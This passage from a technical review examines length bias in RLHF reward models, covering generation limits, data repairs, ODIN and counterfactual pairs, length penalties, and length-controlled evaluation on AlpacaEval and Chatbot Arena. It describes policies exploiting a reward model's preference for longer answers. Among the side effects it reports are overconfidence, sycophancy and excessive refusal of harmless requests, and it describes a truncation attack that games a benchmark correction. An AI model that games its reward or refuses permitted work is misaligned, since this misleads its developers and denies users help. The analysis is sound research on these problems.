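*ReToolSQL* (2026), a recipe for training models to write database queries, uses the same kind of penalty between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, with a maximum of half a point. Within their penalty ranges, the two recipes deduct almost the same amount per token, about 0.00025 points, and below those ranges they deduct nothing. A policy whose answers average 1,500 tokens could grow them to nearly four times that length before *ReToolSQL*'s penalty began, so a preference for length could have a large effect without being penalized.

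Another option is to score the unfinished text. Li and colleagues could do this because their critic can also score partial solutions. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half of the solutions in each batch were unfinished, but the policy still did better on test problems than one trained with PPO and correct labels under the same limit.

### Recognising a censored result

The most useful figure is the share of answers that reach the limit. If it is near zero, the limit is not distorting the measured average, but if it is large, the average is too low and two policies that tend toward very different lengths can look alike. In the theoretical example above, halving β had an effect of 144 tokens without a limit and 19 tokens with a limit of 300.

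The median length is more robust to a generation limit than the mean, because cutting answers off at the limit does not change the median as long as fewer than half of them reach it. Using the median would still not have helped for Stack.

In three runs by Li and colleagues with a pass-or-fail reward, 26.5–28.5% of training solutions reached the limit of 5,120 tokens. On test problems with a limit of 12,288 tokens, only 1.1–1.8% did. The test problems differed from the training problems, but the result suggests that these policies could finish if they had more room. It can't show what they would have learned with a higher training limit.

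*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reproduced a reward formula that rises in proportion to length and adds points for a correct answer. Under this strong incentive for length, many answers hit the generation limit before reaching a conclusion, and performance fell sharply.

A generation limit can affect training even when few answers reach it. *DLER* (2025) describes a run with a 4,000-token limit in which answers settled at about 2,000 tokens. For many prompts, all 16 sampled answers had exceeded the limit and received zero reward, so the policy learned nothing from them. It learned instead from easy prompts, where short answers were enough. Developers should therefore track the share of answers that reach the limit throughout the run, along with the share of prompts for which every answer is too long.

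### Repairing the training data

Singhal and colleagues also tried three changes to the reward model's training data. Balancing removes pairs until the preferred answer is longer by a given amount as often as it is shorter by that amount. Augmentation adds pairs in which an answer to the prompt is preferred to an answer taken from another prompt. The third change keeps only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, which make up about half the data.

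| Dataset | Reward model's data | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Policy's answers, in tokens | Win rate against ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Ordinary | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
| | Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | no result | no result |
| | Augmented | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| | Low confidence | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |
| Stack | Ordinary | 70.0% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
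| | Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| | Augmented | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| | Low confidence | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |
| RLCD | Ordinary | 80.0% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| | Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| | Augmented | 80.0% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |
| | Low confidence | 77.2% | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |

Balancing worked best on Stack. The policy's answers became 27% shorter than before training, and the policy won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO even though its reward model was less accurate. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely more accurate than chance, so a policy could learn little from it.

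The correlation between reward and length predicted the policy's answer length poorly. On RLCD, augmentation cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, but answers grew to 112 tokens, compared with 94 without augmentation. On WebGPT, using the low-confidence data barely changed the correlation, but answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 230 without this change. The low-confidence reward model may have had a smaller range of scores, which would weaken its effect on the policy at the same β without changing the correlation.

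### Separating length from quality

Chen and colleagues' ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Both use the same underlying language model, and their sum has to predict the human preferences. Writing $r^Q$ and $r^L$ for the two outputs, the training loss also includes

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L).$$

Minimising this pushes the quality output's correlation with length toward zero and the length output's toward one. Another term keeps the two outputs' weights orthogonal. The policy then trains on the quality output alone.

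On held-out pairs from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, ODIN's quality output had a correlation of −0.03 with length. Its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. When answers averaged more than 210 tokens, policies trained with ODIN's quality output as the reward had higher win scores than the best ordinary policies of similar length. Eight students who compared answers from policies of similar length also preferred ODIN's.

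But ODIN's quality output still picked the preferred answer 82.4% of the time when people had preferred the longer one and 45.4% when they had preferred the shorter one. The ordinary model's figures were 86.8% and 39.3%, so ODIN removed only about a fifth of the gap between the two cases. One explanation is that the loss measures correlation with length across a batch of answers to different prompts, which can be zero even if the model still favors longer answers to the same prompt. Some of the gap may also reflect real differences in quality.

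Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, object to removing length from every score, because some questions need long answers. Their reward model also has a quality output and a length output, but keeps both and adds a weight $g(x)$ that depends on the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + g(x)\, r^L(x,y).$$

They trained four reward models on the WebGPT data and used each to train a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna policy, with β at 0.007. The starting policy's answers averaged 198 tokens.

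| Reward model | Correlation with length | Errors when the longer answer was preferred | Errors when the shorter answer was preferred | Policy's answers, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 19% | 64% | 261 |
| Balanced data | −0.11 | 44% | 37% | 125 |
| ODIN | −0.07 | 45% | 39% | 206 |
| Adaptive | −0.02 | 30% | 47% | 228 |

The uniform corrections reduced errors when the shorter answer was better but more than doubled them when the longer answer was better. The policies showed a similar pattern. In GPT-4o's judgment, ODIN's policy won 26% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 40% on prompts where people had preferred the longer answer. On the other prompts, it won 30% and lost 22%. The adaptive policy won more often than it lost on both kinds of prompt.

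This supports the case against uniform correction, but less strongly than it may seem. Bu and colleagues call a prompt length-sensitive if the preferred answer in its pair was the longer one. That answer may have been preferred for reasons unrelated to length, and any reward model that favours length will do well on pairs selected this way. A better test would classify prompts by an independent judgement of whether they need detail.

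The balanced and ODIN reward models had almost the same correlation with length, but one policy wrote 125 tokens and the other 206. The adaptive model's correlation was closest to zero, but its policy wrote the longest answers of the three. Bu and colleagues also note that some combinations of model and dataset did not lead to length exploitation in their preliminary experiments.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, give another reason not to make quality and length unrelated: users sometimes ask for a particular length. Their method keeps the answer fixed and changes the prompt. A 200-word answer should score lower if the prompt asks for at most 100 words, and the reward model learns from such comparisons to treat length as something a user can request. In their tests, this reduced length bias and helped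 models follow length instructions.

### Counterfactual pairs

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) build training pairs that separate length from content. They start with a pair in which the longer answer, A, beat the shorter one, B. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A to B's length, or B to A's, without changing the meaning. If a reference reward model usually reverses its choice after such rewrites, they conclude that A won because of its length, and they train the new reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also have GPT-4o-mini write a worse version of A at the same length, and train the reward model to prefer the original.

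About 47% of the 49,861 pairs they tested met this criterion. However, no person judged the rewritten pairs again, and shortening an answer can remove useful detail. Some of the new labels may therefore penalise an answer for content that the rewriting removed.

They trained 3-billion-parameter policies with PPO. The policy trained with the repaired reward model wrote answers 45% shorter than the one trained with the ordinary reward model, and its win rate against a Llama 2 chat model was 32.6%, compared with 28.5% for the other policy. A policy trained with their own version of ODIN wrote slightly shorter answers than the policy with the repaired reward model, but its win rate was 11.3%.

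The repaired reward model was inaccurate in general, averaging 51% on RewardBench. On pairs where people had preferred a considerably shorter answer, the repair raised its accuracy from 25% to 49%, which is about chance. The repair seems to have removed a strong preference for length without adding much ability to judge quality, which makes the policy's improvement surprising.

The ordinary reward model's scores rose strongly with length, yet the policy trained against it wrote answers of nearly the same average length as the starting policy's (2,048 compared with 2,061). This could be because of a generation limit, a high β, or little variation in length among the policy's answers to the same prompt.

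### Removing the incentive or blocking its expression

In the theoretical example, doubling β to 0.10 reduces the average answer from 344 tokens to 272, and so does a penalty of 0.001 points per token. But doubling β also limits improvements unrelated to length. Suppose the reward model also gives 0.12 points for each standard deviation of accuracy, and accuracy is unrelated to length. At the original β, the optimal policy's accuracy improves by 2.4 standard deviations. Doubling β halves that gain, while the length penalty doesn't affect it.

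Raising the KL coefficient β, limiting generation length and omitting long answers all make it harder for the policy to act on the reward model's preference for longer answers, but they don't remove that preference. Singhal and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Across their changes to PPO, most of the reward that remained on WebGPT and RLCD still came from writing longer answers.

A length penalty reduces the incentive to write longer answers, and removes it if λ matches the slope of reward against length. Repaired reward models aim to do the same without a separate penalty, although ODIN's uneven accuracy suggests that a repair can be incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues warn that removing the incentive for length can push the policy toward other features. The pass-or-fail reward used by Li and colleagues removes the incentive to lengthen a solution that already passes.

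The distinction matters when someone reuses the reward model in another run. If they lower β to 0.025 in the example, answers grow to 488 tokens with the original reward model, or to 344 if the length penalty stays in place. With a reward model whose score does not change with length, answers stay at 200 tokens. To check whether the incentive to lengthen answers remains, a developer can continue training for a few hundred steps with a lower β and a higher generation limit. If answers start to lengthen, the earlier restraints were probably only blocking the incentive.

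## Side effects: what changed when length was held down

Limiting length can change other features of a policy's answers, because short answers differ from long ones in more than length. Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when a correction for one bias shifts the policy toward another. They trained policies with and without a length penalty, and under the stronger penalty the policies got more trivia questions wrong and stated slightly more confidence in their answers.

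### A length penalty that cost accuracy

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models in the audits above, as the reward model. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of user requests. Each run lasted 600 steps, with β at 0.02, four answers per prompt and a generation limit of 256 tokens. The researchers subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and ran each λ setting (0, 4 and 8) with four random seeds.

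The researchers then tested the policies' knowledge. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the policy had to reply with a letter. On 1,000 from the trivia set TriviaQA, it had to write the answer and state the probability that it was right, and a Claude model checked the answers. To test for sycophancy, they questioned the policy's correct answers and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The table gives averages over the seeds, with 95% intervals in brackets.

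| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Correct answers dropped when questioned | 65% | 58% (52–64) | 65% (59–70) | 60% (54–66) |

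Stated confidence also became less informative. The chance that a right answer had a higher stated probability than a wrong one fell from 72% at λ = 0 to 65% at λ = 8.

The runs with λ at 0 show that the penalty caused these changes. They used the same reward model, prompts and number of steps, but left TriviaQA accuracy and stated confidence about where they had been before training. Without these runs, reinforcement learning itself could have been the cause, since other researchers have linked ordinary RLHF to overconfidence.

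However, the damage is clear only at λ = 8, where answers became shorter than they were before training. At λ = 4, length returned to roughly its starting level, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were small enough to be noise. This is good evidence that pushing answers below their original length can do harm, but weaker evidence that preventing growth does. There was also little growth to prevent, since unpenalised training added only 12 tokens, although the 256-token limit may have limited that growth.

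Results at λ = 8 must have varied a lot between seeds. Sampling 1,000 questions would by itself give an interval of about three points either side of 41%, but the actual interval runs from 29% to 52%.

### Confidence or brevity

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the reward model's preference for confident answers. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and the policy can then raise its score by sounding sure. Independent evidence also suggests that reward models penalize hedging. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers and had five reward models, including Skywork-Llama-8B, compare them with incorrect ones. The hedge lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

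A simpler explanation is that short answers leave less room to reason or hedge, however the reward model scores confidence. The penalised policies probably picked up a habit in training that carried over to the TriviaQA questions, rather than being held back by a lack of room during the test itself. The TriviaQA prompt asks for a best guess and a probability, so even the unpenalised policies had little room to reason.

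The confidence explanation fits the figures only in part. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between average stated confidence and accuracy widened from 24 percentage points to 43. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of that 19-point increase, and higher stated confidence for only four. If the policy had only learned to state higher confidence, it would have given the same answers with higher probabilities, so most of the increase needs another explanation. The policy may have learned to answer carelessly or to stop too soon, which would lower accuracy more on questions that require a written answer than on multiple-choice questions. The researchers did not measure whether it refused more questions, which would also lower accuracy.

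The theory does not separate the two explanations either. If λ is the penalty per token, the covariance rule implies that adding it changes the average of another feature $f$ by about

$$-\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, L).$$

If confident answers tend to be shorter, the covariance is negative and the penalty raises confidence. The reward model's preference for confidence does not appear in this term, because it affects the policy with or without the penalty. The same is true in the simplified model that Lamparth and colleagues use in their proofs, where confidence would shift just as much if the reward model were indifferent to it. It can therefore be misleading to say that optimisation pressure moves from length to confidence.

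Another set of runs, trained with the length penalty alone, could help to decide. The researchers could replace the reward model's scores with a constant and stop training when answers average 170 tokens. If accuracy and confidence changed as much as before, the reward model's preference for confidence would not be needed to explain the result. The researchers suggest a different check, which they did not run. It would test whether the reward model scores confident answers higher when comparing the policy's answers of equal length.

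Other length penalties may have other side effects. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, a 2025 study by Yuchun Miao and colleagues, applied the length penalty of Singhal and colleagues to three policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was a tendency to refuse out of excessive caution, almost the opposite of overconfidence. The study showed this tendency only through examples and did not measure it against an unpenalised policy.

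Sycophancy may be another side effect. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged all of these posters to be at fault. After allowing for differences between models and between posts, replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might encourage endorsement. The GRPO runs did not test this. They measured a different kind of sycophancy, whether the policy gives way when questioned. The Reddit data also mostly compare different models' replies to the same post, whereas the covariance rule depends on how one policy's answers to the same prompt vary.

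### Four outcomes behind one audit

The theorem mentioned in the section on audits is about what we can conclude from scores on a fixed set of answers. Its proof uses a case simple enough to work through by hand.

Suppose a reward model scores answers on length, stated confidence and accuracy, giving one point per standard deviation of each, but users care only about accuracy. A developer corrects the reward model by subtracting the points for length. The three features are uncorrelated in the answers used for the audit, so the audit shows the weight on length dropping from one to zero while the other two weights stay at one.

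The developer trains four policies, with β at 1. In each reference policy's answers, the features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and confidence is uncorrelated with accuracy. The policies differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. Compared with training on the original reward, training on the corrected one changes confidence and accuracy each by the negative of its correlation with length.

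| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit gives the same results in all four cases because it uses the same reward models and answers each time. The outcome depends on correlations in the reference policy's answers, which the audit did not measure.

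(The proof itself uses a positive correlation between length and the second feature, so that feature falls. The formal definition of substitution counts any change in another spurious feature, including a fall, which makes the term broader than its name suggests.)

The theorem requires the audit answers to have a different distribution from the reference policy's answers. If a developer audits the reference policy's own answers and knows β, they can estimate the result of training by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. The estimate is poor when training favours answers the reference policy rarely produces. The framework also assumes that training reaches the optimal policy, that rewards are bounded, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. The last assumption is only roughly true of text, since a very short answer can't contain many bullet points.

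The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. In practice, audit scores carry some information about the trained policy. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n performance and 0.61 with PPO performance, as scored by other reward models.

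A developer can always tell the four outcomes apart by optimising one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then measuring true quality and every other spurious feature in both policies' answers. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which are stated in terms of how quality and those features change. It is harder to do in practice, because the developer needs a good measure of quality and a complete list of spurious features. With MMLU as the only measure of quality, and no check on confidence, the runs at λ = 8 would have looked like a success, with shorter answers and no loss of accuracy.

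If quality falls, the developer can repeat the test with a weaker correction. If some weaker correction improves on the original reward, the full one was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed useful information along with the bias, and changing its strength won't fix that.

### Retesting two corrections with best-of-n

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length bias. One comes from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* and works on the scores alone. For each answer, it takes a fixed share of the other answers, those closest in length, and fits a straight line to their scores. The retest used the closest third. An answer whose length differs by $d$ gets the weight

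$$\left(1 - \left(\frac{d}{d_{\max}}\right)^3\right)^3,$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the difference at the edge of the group. An answer halfway to the edge therefore counts 67% as much as one of equal length. The method then repeats the fit, giving less weight to answers whose scores lie far from the fitted value and none to those at least six times the median distance away. Finally, it subtracts the fitted value from each answer's score.

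Because this fit pools answers to different prompts, it can create a new bias against longer answers. Suppose length makes no difference to the scores of answers to the same prompt, but prompts that draw longer answers also tend to draw higher-scoring ones. The fitted curve then rises with length. Subtracting it removes the correlation across the pool, but also lowers the score of the longer of two answers to the same prompt relative to the shorter.

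The other correction, from Fein and colleagues, changes the reward model's internal calculation. They compare the activations (the numbers in the network's final layer) for long and short answers to the same prompts. The difference between the two averages, scaled to unit length, gives a direction $p$ associated with length. Before the reward model computes a score from activations $h$, the correction removes the part that lies along this direction:

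$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The long and short answers share their prompts, so differences between prompts affect this estimate less. Removing the direction reduced general accuracy only slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2.

In the retest, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the highest-scoring answer with and without a correction. The table gives the correlation between score and length within each prompt, averaged over 512 AlpacaEval prompts. It also gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the answer selected with the correction would beat the one selected without it if both were equally long.

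| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibrated | Win rate, calibrated | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.005 | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 0.032 | 51.7% |
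| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 0.041 | 51.8% |

Calibration nearly removed the correlation between reward and length across prompts. Only the correlation within prompts matters for best-of-n, however, and after calibration it was negative for four of the five reward models. Three of those four had started with a positive correlation.

On 807 GSM8K mathematics problems, calibration had the opposite effect, and all five within-prompt correlations ended positive, probably because harder problems need longer solutions and get lower scores. The fitted curve would then fall with length, so subtracting it would add points to the longer solutions to each problem. The accuracy of chosen solutions fell most for the Allen Institute's model, from 71.5% to 67.9%. For the other four models, it changed by 0.6 points or less.

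Removing the length direction worked better overall, moving every AlpacaEval correlation toward zero and improving four of the five win rates. But the Allen Institute's model did worse, with a win rate of 46.2%, even though its correlation fell almost to zero. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B did slightly better after calibration, despite ending with the strongest correlation in the table. So the correlation did not predict whether the chosen answers would improve, even when it was measured on the answers that best-of-n chooses from.

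The retest measured length but not confidence or any other feature, so the failures could be substitution or overcorrection. It is not an independent replication, because Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers and were comparing their own correction with a competing one. They did not tune the calibration for each reward model, and picking the best of 64 answers is only a rough stand-in for training. In the original calibration experiments, the reported length-controlled win rates of policies trained with DPO on calibrated scores were about 9.5 percentage points higher for Llama-3-8B, and about seven points higher for Gemma 2 9B, than those of policies trained on uncalibrated scores. Calibration can therefore fail for some reward models and still help in other settings.

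### A survey of 30 papers

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning and found no complete evidence that a correction had improved the policy's answers without changing other spurious features. Five of the corrections made answers worse in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the retest above. Twelve papers reported better answers but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's answers.

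The survey mostly documents missing measurements, so it doesn't show that substitution is common. Some of the reported failures are also uncertain. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* added a length term to DPO for summarisation, and the win rate in one setting fell from about 56% to 45%. The paper did not treat the drop as statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was. The win rates come from one training run per setting and a GPT-4 judge that may have preferred longer summaries.

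Refusals are usually short, so holding length down could make them more common. One of the surveyed papers, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2026), counted them. Best-of-n refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often with the paper's corrected reward model than with the uncorrected one.

George Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Daniel Murfet found a much larger effect in a reward model in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). They changed the weights of the training pairs to reduce the model's biases on RM-Bench, and its accuracy on one group of safety questions fell by 44 percentage points. They traced the fall to giving less weight to pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. They did not train a policy against this reward model, so it is unknown how many more harmless requests such a policy would have refused.

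## Evaluation: what length-controlled scores reveal and what they hide

Many of the comparisons above use win rates, often judged by a language model. If the judge favours long answers, a policy can win more comparisons just by writing more. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This estimate makes comparisons fairer, but it also hides differences in length.

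### A reward for length and nothing else

Singhal and colleagues tested how well a policy could do if its reward ignored content entirely. In the PPO runs with a target length mentioned earlier, the reward was

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{L}{L^*} - 1\right|,$$

where $L$ is the answer's length and $L^*$ the target, which for Stack was 250 tokens. An answer of exactly the target length earns one point, and an answer half that long earns half a point. As a further comparison, the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt from the untrained starting policy and kept the longest.

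The table gives average length in tokens and the win rate against the starting policy, whose answers averaged 100, 203 and 59 tokens on the three datasets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 230; 58% | 257; 58% | 94; 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 118; 56% | 252; 59% | 98; 64% |
| PPO with the length-only reward and no KL penalty | 167; 53% | 248; 58% | 163; 51% |
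| Longest of eight answers, no training | 141; 48% | 249; 57% | 117; 52% |

Each win rate comes from 500 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. The win rates on all three datasets are therefore too close to distinguish the learned reward, which was trained on thousands of preferences, from the length-only reward, which only counts tokens.

The simplest explanation is that the judges, a set of OpenAI models standing in for human raters, preferred long answers. Singhal and colleagues warn that they may have. But the longest-of-eight results don't fit a judge that cares only about length. On WebGPT, those answers were 23 tokens longer on average than the length-trained policy's, yet they won 48% of comparisons and the policy won 56%. On RLCD they were 19 tokens longer and won 52%, compared with 64%. (Stack is uninformative here, because every method produced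 answers close to the evaluation limit of 256 tokens.)

Training on length must have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition and so led the policy to write more descriptive answers. Also, the longest of eight random answers may often be a rambling one, whereas the length-only reward falls once an answer exceeds the target length. The experiment is strong evidence that a win rate can't validate a reward model, but weaker evidence that the judges chose answers by length alone.

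### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark with 805 instructions. The model being tested and a baseline model (GPT-4 Turbo in the version discussed here) each answer every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that changing the prompt alone can shift a model's win rate substantially. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against its own ordinary answers by definition. It scored 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when asked to be concise.

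Their correction starts with a regression that predicts the judge's choice. For a tested model $m$, the baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, it has the form

$$P(m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The parameter $\theta$ is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, $\gamma_x$ describes how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and $\psi$ adjusts the influence of that difficulty for each tested model. In the middle term, $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function never exceeds 1, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a moderately large one.

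Dubois and colleagues first estimate $\gamma_x$ for every instruction from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then hold those values fixed and estimate $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ for each model separately, so that a new entry doesn't change the existing scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability of winning on each instruction and take the average.

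In an invented example with no instruction term, $\theta$ is −0.4 and $\phi$ is 0.8. The tested model's answers are 100 tokens longer than the baseline's on half the instructions and 300 tokens longer on the other half, so $s$ is 100. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, on the first half and 0.8 × tanh(3), or 0.80, on the second. The predicted win rates are 55% and 60%, which average about 57%. Setting the length term to zero lowers the win rate to $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%, so the model looks worse than the baseline instead of better.

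The table shows how asking six models for concise or detailed answers affects their win rates. Each cell gives the rate without length control, then with it.

| Model | Concise answers | Ordinary answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9%; 41.9% | 50.0%; 50.0% | 64.3%; 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%; 23.0% | 18.3%; 23.7% | 24.6%; 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4%; 21.6% | 15.8%; 30.2% | 23.2%; 33.8% |
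| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%; 18.2% | 15.7%; 25.3% | 24.4%; 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4%; 15.8% | 9.2%; 19.3% | 12.8%; 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0%; 4.5% | 2.6%; 5.9% | 2.9%; 6.8% |

The correction also brought the benchmark closer to human judgement. Across 38 models, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few models, the improvement is likely but not certain (bootstrap p = 0.07). Arena voters also tend to favour longer answers, and the Arena ranking used here did not correct for that. The better agreement therefore suggests only that the GPT-4 judge favoured length more than people did.

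### Where the regression can fail

An adversary can exploit the correction by shortening answers. Dubois and colleagues took GPT-4's answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length, although the ordinary win rate was 3.7%. They reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2% by adding a regularisation term that discourages large values of $\phi$, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model's general weakness before it attributes them to length.

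The opposite case, a model that is verbose everywhere, is also difficult. The regression estimates $\phi$ from how a model's results change as its answers become longer or shorter relative to the baseline's. If the answers are always 350 to 450 tokens longer, the tanh term is close to 1 on every instruction and acts as a constant that can't be separated from $\theta$. The regularisation assigns the advantage to $\theta$, so it stays in the length-controlled score. Real models vary more than this, and the correction worked well for GPT-4 Turbo's detailed answers, but it should be least reliable for a policy that training has made uniformly verbose.

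Two simpler methods did less well overall than the regression. The first averaged the win rate on instructions where the tested model wrote the longer answer with the win rate where it wrote the shorter one. The truncation attack raised the score under this method by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 under the regression. The second divided the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The attack raised the score by only 3.6 points, but the method agreed slightly less with Chatbot Arena, and its scores varied more when the prompt asked for shorter or longer answers.

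### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar correction to human votes. LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, already ranked models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to votes. It added four features to the regression: answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, the feature is

$$\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B},$$

rescaled to make it comparable with the others. Dividing by the sum means that proportions matter. A 520-token answer differs from a 500-token one by 0.02 on this measure, while a 40-token answer differs from a 20-token one by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.

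Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than its opponent would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. Unlike AlpacaEval, the Arena regression estimates one length coefficient for all models. It therefore corrects a uniformly verbose model the same way as any other, but it assumes that extra length has the same effect on votes whichever model writes the answer.

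The table shows how some overall rankings from August 2024 changed. Several models could share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for length alone lowered Grok-2 mini by nine places. Controlling for formatting mattered more for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus, even though the formatting coefficients were small. A model's rank depends both on how strongly voters respond to each feature and on how its answers differ from its opponents'. The features also overlap, since long answers tend to contain more lists. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so some of the apparent preference for lists may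 be a preference for length, or the reverse.

The site, now called Arena, still uses style control. In April 2026 it released the history of its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, both with and without style control. Style control is not the default on every leaderboard. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard switched to scores without it in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat, and the company planned to study those effects separately. A coefficient estimated on one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

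### Fairer comparisons, hidden verbosity and different choices

A length-controlled score makes the comparison between two models fairer when length would otherwise have decided it. For example, controlling for length cut the lead of GPT-4 Turbo's detailed answers over its ordinary ones from 14 points to less than two.

The correction can also hide length differences that matter to users. In the same example, the ordinary and detailed answers have similar length-controlled win rates, 50.0% and 51.6%, but users would still have to wait for the longer answers, read them and perhaps pay for them. A policy could double the length of its answers during training without changing its length-controlled win rate. Quite different policies can therefore have the same win rate, just as they can have the same audit scores in the theorem above. Detecting realised exploitation also requires measuring answer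 lengths before and after training on the same prompts.

Length control can also change which model a developer chooses, or which training recipe they copy. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, a Snorkel model trained with DPO, which also picked the best of 16 answers, had a win rate of 34.9%, compared with 29.0% for Claude 3 Opus. After length control, the Snorkel model had 30.0% and Claude 3 Opus had 40.4%. Dubois and colleagues observe that the models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the hypothesis that they had exploited the benchmark's preference for length.

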